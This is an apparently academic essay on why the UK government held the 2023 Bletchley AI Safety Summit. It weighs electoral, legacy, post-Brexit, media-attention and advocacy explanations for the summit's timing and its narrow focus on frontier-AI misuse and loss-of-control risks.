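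If any agenda could have produced favourable television coverage, the wish for votes does not explain why the government chose this one. Someone defending the electoral explanation could say that the agenda hardly mattered because voters would see only the coverage. In support, they could cite Gill (2023), whose *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* describes prime-time news dominated by driverless cars and possible cures for cancer, which he thought would have felt like a clear win for Sunak.

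China's invitation is stronger evidence against an electoral motive. Putnam argued that leaders have invested in a particular group of supporters and hesitate to endorse even a popular agreement that might drive some of them away. Some Conservative MPs objected to inviting Beijing. Sunak could have held a summit of allies and still been photographed with Kamala Harris, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, without a quarrel in his own party. He instead chose the option that was harder at home, which Putnam presumed leaders would avoid when they had to choose.

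The weight the invitation to China deserves as evidence depends on how much the quarrel over it was likely to harm Sunak. The critics could not block the summit, since it needed no vote, and few people choose a party for its China policy. Gill thought afterwards that Sunak had survived the controversy, but the risk as it looked during the summer is more informative. The invitation makes vote-seeking less likely as the main motive, though it could still have been one of several.

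The summit could also have embarrassed him. Harris confirmed her attendance only a week before it opened, and Gill doubted that Sunak had the stature to convene a global summit so late in his term. Before it met, Gill called it "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner", and afterwards he concluded that the electorate was unlikely to notice it much. Both articles give the same commentator's opinion, although the surveys support it. They also concern the summit's effect, and Sunak may have hoped for more than he got. Still, a government so far behind had good reason to study what voters cared about, and it probably did not expect frontier AI to win many votes.

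### A legacy before the deadline

Before the summit, Gill suggested that Sunak, with "perhaps less than a year remaining in office", might have seen leadership on AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy. He thought this could explain the rush to hold an international meeting before Britain had settled its own rules. Gill also said Sunak should be taken at his word that the subject mattered.

The wish for a legacy explains the timing slightly better than a search for votes does. A leader who expects to lose has to start early enough to finish, and an early election or a revolt in his party could leave him even less time. A summit in 2023 left Sunak some months to set up the institute and see a second summit arranged, while one in the autumn of 2024 might have come too late. But his need for a legacy began in October 2022, and it does not explain why he chose AI safety in June 2023 rather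 than, for example, clean energy.

The summit's scope fits the theory that Sunak wanted a legacy, because addressing a danger to all of humanity would earn him a larger place in history than addressing biased hiring software. But a global programme to cure diseases with AI could have done the same, and would have better suited his optimism about technology. China's attendance also fits the theory. A first agreement that included both the United States and China would be more memorable than another statement by allies, and a prime minister thinking beyond the election could more easily accept some anger in his party.

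The legacy explanation succeeds largely because it excludes so little. Sunak picked a subject that voters ignored, so commentators can say he wanted to be remembered, but if he had picked a popular one, they would have said he wanted votes. Together, these motives could explain nearly anything an ambitious politician might do. Gill also mentioned speculation that Sunak might look for work in Silicon Valley after leaving office, which would explain a summit that flattered technology companies, but offered no evidence that Sunak had this in mind.

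If Sunak cared only about his legacy, he should have been wary of a speculative danger, because, as Gill pointed out, history might judge that he had overreacted. He should have preferred an achievement that would look good whether or not the danger was real. The new institute partly fits, since knowing more about advanced models is useful either way. But Sunak also repeated talk of extinction in public a week before the summit, which would look like an overreaction if the danger was not real. This is slight evidence that he believed the danger was real.

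### A role for Britain outside the European Union

In another version of this theory, the summit was meant to show what Britain could do on its own. Ministers had wanted to do this for years. Theresa May's government promised in 2017 that Britain would "lead the world in safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence". In 2021 the technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, wrote that leaving the EU gave Britain a fresh opportunity to set "the global path for digital regulation". Michelle Donelan, technology secretary in 2023, made a similar claim for that year's white paper.

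This ambition lasted for years, which is good evidence that it was real but makes it a poor explanation of the date. Putnam complained that theories based on the strength of a state's institutions could not explain differences between years, because those institutions change slowly. The same objection applies here, because Britain left the EU in January 2020 and the wish for a new role was about as strong in 2021 as in 2023. The lack of a summit in 2019 is easier to explain, since Britain was still a member and May's government was fighting over the terms of departure until she lost office that July. But a government caught up in that fight would have had trouble organising a global summit whatever its motive.

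The post-Brexit explanation accounts for more of the summit's scope. The EU had been working for years on rules for the uses of AI, emphasizing data protection and fundamental rights. By the spring of 2023 it had done less on the most advanced general-purpose models, so a newcomer that wanted to lead would do better to focus on those. The explanation also gives a reason to invite China, because a country trying to prove that it can bring the world together gains more from a guest its allies find difficult than from another ally.

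Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he called the result "something of a coup" for Sunak, since few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have bet on the world letting Britain lead on AI. He also thought British cynicism about government had denied Sunak the credit. Gill agreed that Britain would want to show it could offer a flexible alternative to the EU, but thought Britain had less practical influence outside the bloc.

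London Loves Business reported that only 5 per cent of voters named Europe or Brexit as an important issue in November 2023, the lowest share since December 2015. If the summit was meant to show that Brexit had been worthwhile, the audience is therefore more likely to have been foreign governments, investors and the Conservative Party than voters. For the first two, this explanation is nearly the same as the realist one based on status. Domestic politics adds a reason for Britain in particular to want the role, because ministers who had promised that leaving the EU would bring new freedom needed examples of it.

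### Labour and the credit

A week before the summit, Labour's shadow tech minister, Alex Davies-Jones, complained in PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit* that the government had told her party nothing about it, and that Labour was getting its information from contacts in industry, universities and civil society. Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, confirmed that neither he nor the rest of the opposition front bench had been invited. He spoke at an independent fringe event instead, and said most of those attending the summit were keen to be bipartisan and had approached him.

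Keeping Labour out is only weak evidence that Sunak wanted the credit for himself. Governments seldom share such occasions with their opponents, so he would have been nearly as likely to do it if he had acted purely from fear of AI. The exclusion fits badly with the version of the legacy explanation in which Sunak wanted the new institute to outlast him. The polls implied that Labour would be in charge of it within fifteen months, so he would have had good reason to brief the party.

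The summit also gave the Conservatives little to campaign on. Party strategists usually look for issues that force the other side into an unpopular position, and Labour took none. Davies-Jones thought the dangers of AI should not be "party political". Kyle objected to the Bletchley Declaration because he thought Sunak had done too little, and he wanted binding requirements on the companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues report that he called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned of threats to national security and then declined to rush into action. Because the government had made sure the summit imposed no costs on companies, Labour could support its purpose and still attack its results.

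Labour kept supporting the AI Safety Institute after winning the 2024 election, when it had no reason to protect Sunak's reputation. This counts against the view that the whole exercise was publicity, though Sunak may still have hoped to benefit from it. Labour had been demanding stricter oversight of AI companies, so it would probably have wanted a public body to test their models whoever had founded it.

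## Why 2023: the evidence on timing

Prime ministers before Sunak could also have held a summit on AI. On 16 April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK*, which recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Theresa May was prime minister for the first fifteen months of that period and Boris Johnson for the last five, but neither held one. Comparing those twenty months with 2023 shows which conditions had changed. Because several changed together, the comparison can narrow the possible causes but not isolate one.

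### The summit proposed in 2018

The peers proposed a different kind of event. They recommended working with "Government-sponsored AI organisations" in other leading countries to agree international norms (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK gov't & companies urged to actively shape AI's development*). Low (2018), reposting a news report from that month, gave the purpose as a common framework for developing and using AI ethically. The committee thought that many hopes and fears about AI were exaggerated and that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". If anyone in Downing Street remembered the recommendation in 2023, they took little from it beyond the format and the host country.

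Public attention was already high in 2018. SCL's *AI*, a piece for a British society of technology lawyers, introduced the Lords report by remarking that the media covered AI or robotics almost every day. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites two studies that counted coverage. In one, coverage by leading English-language outlets peaked in 2018 and then declined. In the other, about 40 per cent of all mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 came in 2018. The committee therefore made its proposal at about the time Downs would have expected governments to be busiest.

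The government founded a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018, and WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) described how ministers meant it to work alongside an Office for Artificial Intelligence and an AI Council. So a surge of attention brought new institutions, as Downs's theory implies, but no summit.

Warnings were also easy to find in 2018, but they came from different people than in 2023. The SCL writer quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, calling AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The writer counted as optimistic the view of Sundar Pichai, whose company owned DeepMind, that AI was more profound than electricity or fire. Nothing in 2018 resembled the statement of May 2023, in which the heads of the three leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic, which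 did not exist in 2018, ranked the risk from AI with nuclear war.

Prime ministers were interested in AI well before 2023, so interest alone can't explain the summit's timing. Theresa May promoted the technology at Davos in January 2018, and four months later she announced a national "mission" to use it to prevent disease and diagnose it earlier, as Computer Weekly reported. Boris Johnson came closer to the concerns of 2023. In September 2019, three months before the committee's deadline, he asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues note that the speech led to no immediate policy. Johnson may have been mostly joking, but his example shows that a prime minister can talk publicly about extinction, with a proposal for a summit already on file, and still not call one.

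Officials were less ready in 2018. Two ministers of state, Gyimah and James (2018), welcomed the committee's report in a covering letter that stressed their wish to make Britain a global centre for AI. The full response, the UK government's *AI in the UK* (2018), came out on 28 June, 73 days after the report. Sunak's government announced a summit 70 days after its white paper. The 2018 government saw public alarm mainly as something to prevent. In a debate that November, recorded in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), one peer asked how to stop AI from becoming the next GM, meaning a useful technology that some people had turned against. The minister agreed that such "chilling effects" could limit the benefits.

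By May 2023 Sunak had a £100 million taskforce on advanced models and an adviser, Matt Clifford, suited to running a summit. Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the taskforce that spring and later led the negotiations at Bletchley, according to TIME.

Three differences between the two periods could therefore matter: the heads of the laboratories were giving the warnings, someone in government had the job of acting on them, and the fight over Brexit, which had consumed May's government and Johnson's first months, was over. Brexit alone might explain why there was no summit in 2019, but not why there was none in 2021 or 2022, when the government had both an Office for Artificial Intelligence and a national AI strategy.

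### From the white paper to the announcement

The first months of 2023 offer a second comparison, because attention to AI had already soared and Sunak was already in office. Yet in the government's white paper of 29 March, ministers wrote that specific action on large models would be premature. This suggests that those two conditions were either insufficient or slow to take effect. The table shows how long before the 7 June announcement each event took place.

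| Event | Date | Days before the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 189 |
| Government publishes the white paper | 29 March 2023 | 70 |
| Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google becomes public | 1 May | 37 |
| G7 leaders finish their meeting in Hiroshima | 21 May | 17 |
| Sunak meets the heads of the three laboratories | 24 May | 14 |
| Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | 30 May | 8 |

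The change after March was quick, at seventy days, but less sudden than that figure suggests. Verdict (2023), a business and technology site, called it a "hasty reversal". But the government had promised in 2021 to publish the white paper the following year and had set out its main ideas in July 2022, so much of the thinking in it predated ChatGPT. Sunak also kept the paper's central conclusion, and in October he was still against rushing to regulate. The difference was that he now said more about the danger of AI and wanted an international event about it.

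Sunak seems to have begun this change in April or early May. Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, said Sunak only began sounding the alarm in earnest after the pause letter of March (*World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit*, ITPro Today, 2023). He thought everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" until then. That was unfair to the British critics of the white paper, and Tudorache had a rival approach to defend, but his dating fits the other evidence. Hinton, a British pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the risks. In mid-May Altman asked American senators to regulate AI. Sunak was among the leaders calling for "guardrails" at Hiroshima on 19–21 May.

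The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, published on 30 May 2023, came too late to start Sunak's shift on AI risk. Blewett (2023), in *Sunak and AI leaders discuss 'existential threats' and disinformation fears*, reported on 24 May that Sunak had been hardening his tone. A joint statement by Sunak and three AI executives that day already listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The Center's statement made the same fear front-page news and may well have made a summit easier to announce.

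Meanwhile, on 11 May, members of the European Parliament agreed on a draft of the AI Act that placed obligations on providers of large language models. The day after visiting Downing Street, Altman said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the threat a day later. Verdict, citing the Financial Times, reported that British officials wanted an approach less "draconian" than European law but stricter than the "blasé" American one. The laboratories therefore had a commercial reason to encourage a British initiative in those weeks, and Britain had a reason to act quickly.

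Sunak visited Washington on 7 and 8 June and obtained Biden's support there. The trip probably explains why he announced the summit that week and not in July, since governments like to have something to announce on such visits.

### Press coverage before and after ChatGPT

For the attention theories, the size of the surge matters as well as its date. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. The articles were published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, a period ending on 31 May 2023, a week before Sunak's announcement.

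Ryazanov and colleagues found an average of 132 articles a month before the release and 842 after it, about a 6.4-fold increase. This is a better figure to use than the tenfold rise described in their abstract, but it may still be slightly high, because they found the articles through Google searches, and Google may favour recent pages.

They then used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning, a theft or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warnings became three times as common relative to everything else. Two people also read 200 danger-related sentences from each half of the year. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent.

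Little of this new worry was about extinction. Most of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses, such as fraud, and from vague references to the dangers of AI. Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do a wide range of tasks as well as people, made up about 1.9 per cent of the total both before and after the release, though their number rose from 15 to 100.

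These figures partly support Downs's theory. Coverage rose and became more alarmed well before Sunak took up the dangers of AI, as the theory requires. But the press worried mostly about scams and cheating, and Sunak took up existential threats, so he probably got that concern elsewhere. The sample leaves out paywalled newspapers, which ministers and their advisers may read more than the public does. In one of these, the Financial Times, the investor Ian Hogarth argued for slowing the "race to God-like AI", and in June Sunak put him in charge of the taskforce. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that the coverage influenced anyone in government, or that ChatGPT caused each change they found.

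### Who proposed the summit

Specialists with access to the Prime Minister are the more likely source, and his best-known meeting with them was on 24 May. Published accounts disagree about what happened at that meeting. Ritchie and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the three executives discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

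TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies partly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak took the initiative. By its account, the group talked politely about what AI could do for the British economy until Sunak surprised the executives by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the summit, which Britain "was planning to host that November", and got each of them to agree to give the government access to new models before release.

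The declaration described in the second account is the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety did not publish until six days after the meeting. Sunak might have known about it in advance, since the organisers must have collected signatures before publishing it, and one of the visitors or an adviser could have told him. Otherwise, the sources have probably merged this meeting with a later conversation. The pause letter had been public for two months, but the three executives had not signed it.

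The mention of November is also doubtful, because the government did not name the month until August. The words about November are TIME's narration, not a quotation from anyone in the room, so the journalist may have been telling readers in 2025 which summit he meant. If so, Sunak might have invited the executives to a summit he was still considering, and "already planned" would be too strong.

The executives' surprise is also odd. Three days earlier Sunak had joined the call for guardrails at Hiroshima, and according to Verdict he had invited the executives to discuss the risks. Perhaps they expected him to be less blunt.

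Politico's version has no such problem with dates, but Ritchie and colleagues report it second-hand and do not say who told Politico. They add that the executives' suggestion echoed the Lords committee's 2018 proposal, but this is the historians' own comparison and doesn't show that anyone present had heard of the proposal.

Documents from the day do not show whether the executives had just proposed a summit or Sunak had already been planning one and was saving the news for Washington. In the joint statement that Blewett quoted, Sunak and the executives mentioned "possible avenues for international collaboration on AI safety and regulation" but not a summit, and they would have written much the same in either case.

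Sunak later told The New York Times, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that the executives had described how fast AI was improving and how deeply it would affect the state, jobs and national security. He said the speed of progress had surprised the executives themselves. In this account the executives bring the alarming news, which fits Politico's version somewhat better than TIME's. But Sunak was explaining the origins of the AI Safety Institute, and none of his quoted remarks address who suggested the summit. The magazine article *What did the bletchley ai summit actually achieve?* (2023) called the summit Sunak's "brainchild", which may mean only that he announced it.

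Those involved also had reasons to prefer one story to the other. A prime minister's former staff would want him to get credit for the idea, and people close to the laboratories might want to be remembered for asking governments to act. The June announcement gave no month, venue or settled scope, which is slightly more likely if the idea was a few weeks old than if officials had been working on it since the winter. That would fit a suggestion made on 24 May, but it would fit equally well if Clifford or someone else in government had thought of the summit in early May. In that case both accounts could be partly right, with the executives encouraging a plan that Sunak had already begun to form. A minute or an email about a summit, dated before 24 May, would rule out the simplest version of Politico's story.

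The two versions have different implications for Kingdon's theory. If the executives proposed the summit, they were acting as policy entrepreneurs while also helping to define the problem, which is the overlap between streams that Khanal and colleagues describe. If Sunak or his staff thought of it, the theory needs an entrepreneur inside government, and Clifford would be the obvious candidate. On either version, Sunak was interested in the dangers before the meeting, though the executives may have given him the idea of a summit or strengthened his resolve.

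### What each theory could have fixed

The attention theories narrowed the likely period the most. Anyone who accepted Downs's account and saw coverage grow in January 2023 had reason to expect governments to respond while the alarm lasted. Kingdon's theory also favoured 2023, because policy windows close within months. Both theories deserve some credit, since realism and domestic politics gave much less reason to prefer 2023 to 2024.

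The earlier peak of attention reduces that credit, because it led to new British bodies in 2018 but no summit. Attention seems to make governments act without determining what they do. Kingdon's followers can say that the political stream was not ready in 2018–19, and the Brexit crisis is evidence for this independent of the missing summit. The theory therefore meets the standard that Zohlnhöfer and others set for it, though the test is an easy one. The theory's claim that proposals are prepared slowly fits the record less well. Ritchie and colleagues describe British work between 2018 and 2023 on OECD principles, technical standards and domestic regulation, but their history does not mention a summit between the Lords report and May 2023, when the idea returns with a new subject.

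May 2023 differs most clearly from both 2018 and the previous March because people who had built the technology were warning about it, both publicly and in private meetings with ministers. Sunak gave this as his own reason on 12 June, when he told a London audience that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us". Kingdon's theory would class such people as problem brokers, and Baumgartner and Jones's would class them as newcomers with a different image of the issue. But neither theory would have led anyone to expect the heads of an industry to describe their own work as a possible cause of extinction. In most of the cases these theories were based on, companies play down the dangers of what they sell. The warnings may also have mattered less than they seem to, and a busy government may simply have needed six months to respond to ChatGPT.

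Theories of attention don't explain why one country rather than another hosted the summit, because readers in India and the United States saw the same surge in coverage as readers in Britain. On all five Indian sites, coverage grew by an order of magnitude after ChatGPT's release, and Fox News published only about 1 per cent of its articles in the sample before the release. The status-seeking version of realism and the post-Brexit explanation account for the location better, because they put Britain near the top of a short list of likely hosts. Krasner's bargaining argument gives Britain a reason to hurry in the spring of 2023, when the EU was extending its draft law to large models, but Britain also had reason to act before the EU in 2021 and 2022, because the EU had been working on that law for about five years. Domestic politics only narrows the timing to the period between Sunak's arrival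 in October 2022 and the last possible election date in January 2025.

Some invented numbers show how far a combination of theories could have gone. Suppose that in January 2023 an observer used the attention theories to put the chance of some government announcing a global AI summit that year at 50 per cent, and used the theories about status and Brexit to put the chance that this government would be Britain's at one in five. The chance of a British announcement in 2023 would then be

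0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

or 10 per cent. If the chance of any government announcing one had been 10 per cent in 2019, the same reasoning would have given Britain 2 per cent for that year. The theories together could have made the summit five times as likely in 2023 as in 2019 and still have left it improbable.

None of them predicted a date. Spread evenly over the year, that 10 per cent gives each fortnight a chance of about 0.4 per cent. By the evening of 24 May, a well-informed reader could have raised this estimate a good deal, knowing that Sunak had changed his tone, was discussing international cooperation with the laboratories and would be in Washington two weeks later. Kingdon comes closest to explaining the Washington visit, since he thought many policy windows open on a regular schedule, but no one could have used his theory to predict which of a prime minister's foreign visits would matter.

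## Why frontier risk only: the evidence on scope

Sunak committed Britain to a summit almost three months before his government published its focus. Officials settled the subject during that time, but nobody has published their discussions. The remaining evidence is the wording of successive documents, who advised the government that summer, and which subjects the government left out.

### From "the risks of AI" to misuse and loss of control

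In its June announcement, the UK government promised measures to evaluate and monitor "the most significant risks from AI" and referred to the previous week's statement on extinction risk. The danger to humanity was therefore prominent from the start, but the phrase "most significant risks" was broad enough to allow a session on fraud or unemployment too.

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit, and the first three mention frontier AI by name. It said the summit would focus on risks "created or significantly exacerbated by the most powerful AI systems", such as the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. Formal talks with other countries and leading developers began only that week, so foreign governments probably had little say in the choice of focus, though some may have given their views informally. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary,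 had met civil society groups the week before, when it was already late to change the plan.

In its scope paper of late September, the UK government defined AI safety as preventing and reducing every kind of harm from AI, including psychological and economic harm to individuals. But it focused the summit mainly on misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies and national policies. It also included a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, so the summit's scope was not limited to frontier AI. Donelan went further than the paper, telling Politico in an interview quoted by the writer Helen Beetham that the summit would be "exclusively" about the risks and opportunities of frontier AI.

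The definition of frontier AI covered models that matched or exceeded the best then available. But Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, wrote on X that it would mostly mean models due for release in 2024, according to Tech Monitor. The difference matters because an unreleased model cannot yet have harmed anyone. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* of 25 October counted the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as frontier AI, so the definition included systems already in daily use. The law firm Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* pointed out that the image generator DALL·E 3 still fell outside the definition because it could not perform a wide enough variety of tasks.

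By then the scope had begun to widen. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the discussion paper covered societal harms as well as misuse and loss of control. Three of the roundtables in the government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. CSIS describes a fourth topic, the spread of AI through society, which included bias, lost jobs and disinformation.

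### What the Declaration brought back

The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, although five weeks earlier the scope paper had left bias and other social harms to other forums. The scope had begun to widen in Britain before the summit. People who attended the government's preparatory events in October broadly accepted the frontier risks but added deepfakes and disinformation, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*. On the first day of the summit, Kamala Harris made a similar case in London. Politico observed that her remarks echoed the concerns of civil society, as reported in the *Data Policy Digest* (2023) from Connected by Data, a British campaign group. Other governments may have asked for these subjects in return for signing, but it is hard to tell who asked for which words without successive drafts of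 the Declaration.

These subjects appear in the Declaration's general paragraphs, while the commitments that follow concern frontier risks. A paragraph on human rights and privacy required nobody to do anything new, and it made signing easier for governments that cared more about those subjects. In Putnam's terms, it enlarged the overlap between win-sets. The testing agreement went a little further, since the UK government (2023) listed societal harms among the risks that governments and companies would test models for.

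This suggests that the host controlled the agenda, which it had set before formal negotiations began, while the guests could influence the wording. If the guests had been able to change the agenda, they would probably have secured a joint project on a subject other than frontier risk, but neither the scientific report nor the testing agreement was one. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*, a British minister later summed up the Declaration as an agreement that AI should be "safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which a summit on nearly any aspect of AI could have endorsed.

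### Laboratories and sympathetic advisers

Critics blamed the summit's narrow scope on the AI laboratories and on advisers close to effective altruism, a movement that began in Oxford and first focused on how charitable donations could do the most good. Some members came to see human extinction through AI as one of the world's most important problems, and the movement's donors have supported both AI safety research and some of the leading laboratories.

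If this explanation is right, people with these views should have had access to ministers before 4 September, and the terms they used should appear in government documents. Ideally, a minute or a recollection would also connect that access to the wording of the documents.

In September 2023, press reports documented this access to government. Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak put in charge of the taskforce in June, had invested in Anthropic. The same month, Clifford told an effective altruist conference in London that people who cared about AI safety should look for ways to join the government, though a government spokesperson said he was not part of the core movement. In July the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, worked on a paper about regulating frontier models with the Centre for the Governance of AI and staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The think tank says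 it presented the paper in Downing Street to an audience that included the Prime Minister's special advisers on AI.

The evidence from vocabulary is weaker. In the scope paper, the government acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI built on those of companies and civil society groups. But the government had already used the term "frontier systems" in June, so the July paper cannot have introduced it. The taskforce's choice of partners also does little to explain the scope. Effective altruist donors had funded three of the four organisations the taskforce named in September, but the announcement came at about the same time as the objectives, so the choice probably reflected the priorities behind them rather than creating those priorities.

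Security officials could also have supplied half of the agenda. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the government listed seven members of the taskforce's advisory board, three of whom held intelligence or national security posts, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Such officials would probably have put biological and cyber-attacks on the agenda without prompting from effective altruists. Loss of control is harder to attribute to them because it had mainly concerned AI safety researchers and the laboratories. One of those researchers, Paul Christiano, also sat on the board. The inclusion of loss of control is therefore the best evidence that effective altruists and AI safety researchers influenced the scope.

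Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, doubted that his colleagues had become more persuasive. Groups like his had petitioned the government for years, and he thought the world had changed more than their lobbying had. His objection is fair, because Sunak's alarm about AI came before these appointments and helps to explain them. But Sunak still had to decide which of AI's dangers the summit should address, and these advisers were well placed to help him.

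The outcome also shows the limits of the campaigners' influence. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals published shortly before the summit, welcomed the summit's focus on extinction risk. But for the outcome to be "adequate", it required everyone present to acknowledge that risk and agree in principle to limit the scaling of AI models, and the governments at Bletchley did neither.

The laboratories did better, because the summit gave them a central part in studying the dangers and imposed no new duties on them. But a government opposed to early regulation could have reached the same result without their advice, and no known minutes record a laboratory asking ministers to leave out jobs or bias. The laboratories also made a concession by promising Britain early access to their models.

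### A sense of crisis

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, uses methods of policy analysis that stress the role of ideas, and finds that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and a frame that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A frame in this sense is much the same as what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy image. Cheung also argues that the power to set the agenda for digital policy is becoming a distinct form of power, which leaves room for the influence of laboratories and advisers.

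If a sense of crisis produced the narrow scope, ministers should have begun to talk of a threat to humanity before they narrowed it, and they did. The March white paper had described existential risks only as high impact but low probability, whereas the June announcement cited experts' fears for humanity. Later statements were more dramatic. The scope paper placed the world "at a crossroads in human history", and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". But these are weaker evidence, because ministers who had chosen the scope for some other reason would probably have defended it in similar language.

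Cheung's account explains the shift in focus from growth to danger better than it explains why the summit prioritised some dangers over others. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* examines the summit alongside the other early international initiatives on generative AI, the G7's Hiroshima process and the OECD's reports. All of them followed the launch of ChatGPT and dealt largely with risks, but only the British initiative gave such priority to misuse and loss of control. The launch therefore did not lead every group of governments to the same agenda.

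The change within Britain was also partial, as the government added a concern with catastrophic risk but kept its earlier approach to other harms. In September it told Parliament that regulators were continuing to work on medical devices, nuclear safety and competition along the lines of the white paper.

### Work that other forums already had in hand

The government's own explanation was that other forums were already dealing with bias, misinformation and automation. If this guided its choice, we would expect officials to have compared the summit with those forums before fixing the scope. They mentioned other forums from the start, but in June they said only that the summit would build on discussions at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and they did not spell out a division of labour until late September. The argument became more explicit as the scope narrowed, so it may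 have guided the choice, or officials may have needed it to defend a choice they had already made. Clifford gave another reason in *What does the future of AI look like?*, where he described misuse and loss of control as the biggest potential risks for the global community.

Some outside observers have accepted the diplomatic argument. CSIS noted that existing processes either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI governance or included mostly advanced economies. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also judged that Bletchley's focus on extreme risks complemented work elsewhere.

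However, the G7 was also working on frontier AI in the same months, writing its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, although its membership was much smaller. A government looking only for a subject that other bodies had neglected could also have chosen the environmental costs of generative AI or the concentration of power in a few companies. Beetham listed both among the subjects unwelcome at the summit, and the scope paper does not name either among the harms that other bodies were addressing. The diplomatic argument is therefore a better explanation of why bias was easy to leave out than of why the government included loss of control.

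### Low costs at home and common dangers abroad

A focus on frontier risk may also have appealed to ministers, who planned no AI bill, because it required little domestic action. A summit on bias would have invited questions about the British state's use of algorithms in policing and border control, and one on jobs would have given trade unions grounds to claim a large role. The best evidence for this explanation would be advice to ministers comparing how much political trouble each possible subject might cause, but no such advice has become public.

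Later research on public opinion is consistent with the theory that ministers wanted a summit that demanded little of them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. Ministers could therefore talk about extinction fairly safely if they wanted to avoid new public demands, though jobs would have been a better topic for winning votes. But the study came out two years after the summit. A voluntary declaration on bias would also have demanded little of governments, so this theory only weakly explains why they chose frontier risk instead.

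If the government chose a subject on which rivals shared an interest, a more distinctive sign would be that it avoided anything the guests did, or might do, to each other. It did this with misuse. The scope paper referred to combating misuse by "non-state actors", and the October release repeated the phrase. CSIS contrasted this with Washington, where debates about AI and cybersecurity treated China itself as a major concern, partly because of industrial espionage against AI laboratories. It also noted that every country at Bletchley was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, so agreement on measures against dangerous pathogens should have been fairly easy.

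The other explanations give much less reason to expect this restriction. A threat to humanity could come from an army as well as from terrorists, and companies worried about foreign spies had no obvious reason to leave states out. The restriction is therefore clearly more likely if the host wanted rivals to attend, whatever effect it had on Beijing's consent. But any diplomat who expects rivals to attend will avoid accusing them, whether the subject is pathogens or faked election videos, so shared interest explains how the government defined misuse but not why it chose frontier AI.

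### The dispute over present harms

More than 100 civil society organisations signed an open letter before the summit calling it "a missed opportunity". According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*, they objected that the event was closed and dominated by big technology firms, excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI, and favoured speculative risks over real harms. Soon after the September paper appeared, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to widen the summit's scope.

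Some critics thought the focus on frontier AI served the companies. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argued that talk of frontier models was a way of suggesting that large firms had to be involved because they built them. *Frontier AI, power, and the public interest*, published at the European University Institute, argued that testing models before release had taken up too much attention, and that it was more important to ask who defines the agenda for these systems and who controls the means of producing them.

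The government replied in the scope paper that it did not mean to minimise other harms, and that a two-day meeting of around 100 people needed a small and focused discussion. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Sunak also noted, in his speech before the summit, that the only people testing frontier models were those who made them. On this view, focusing on the frontier was a way to put large firms under outside scrutiny. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, had defended the summit in June by saying that safe AI required international cooperation for the benefit of everyone, which is a reason to hold a summit but doesn't answer the complaint about which harms it should cover.

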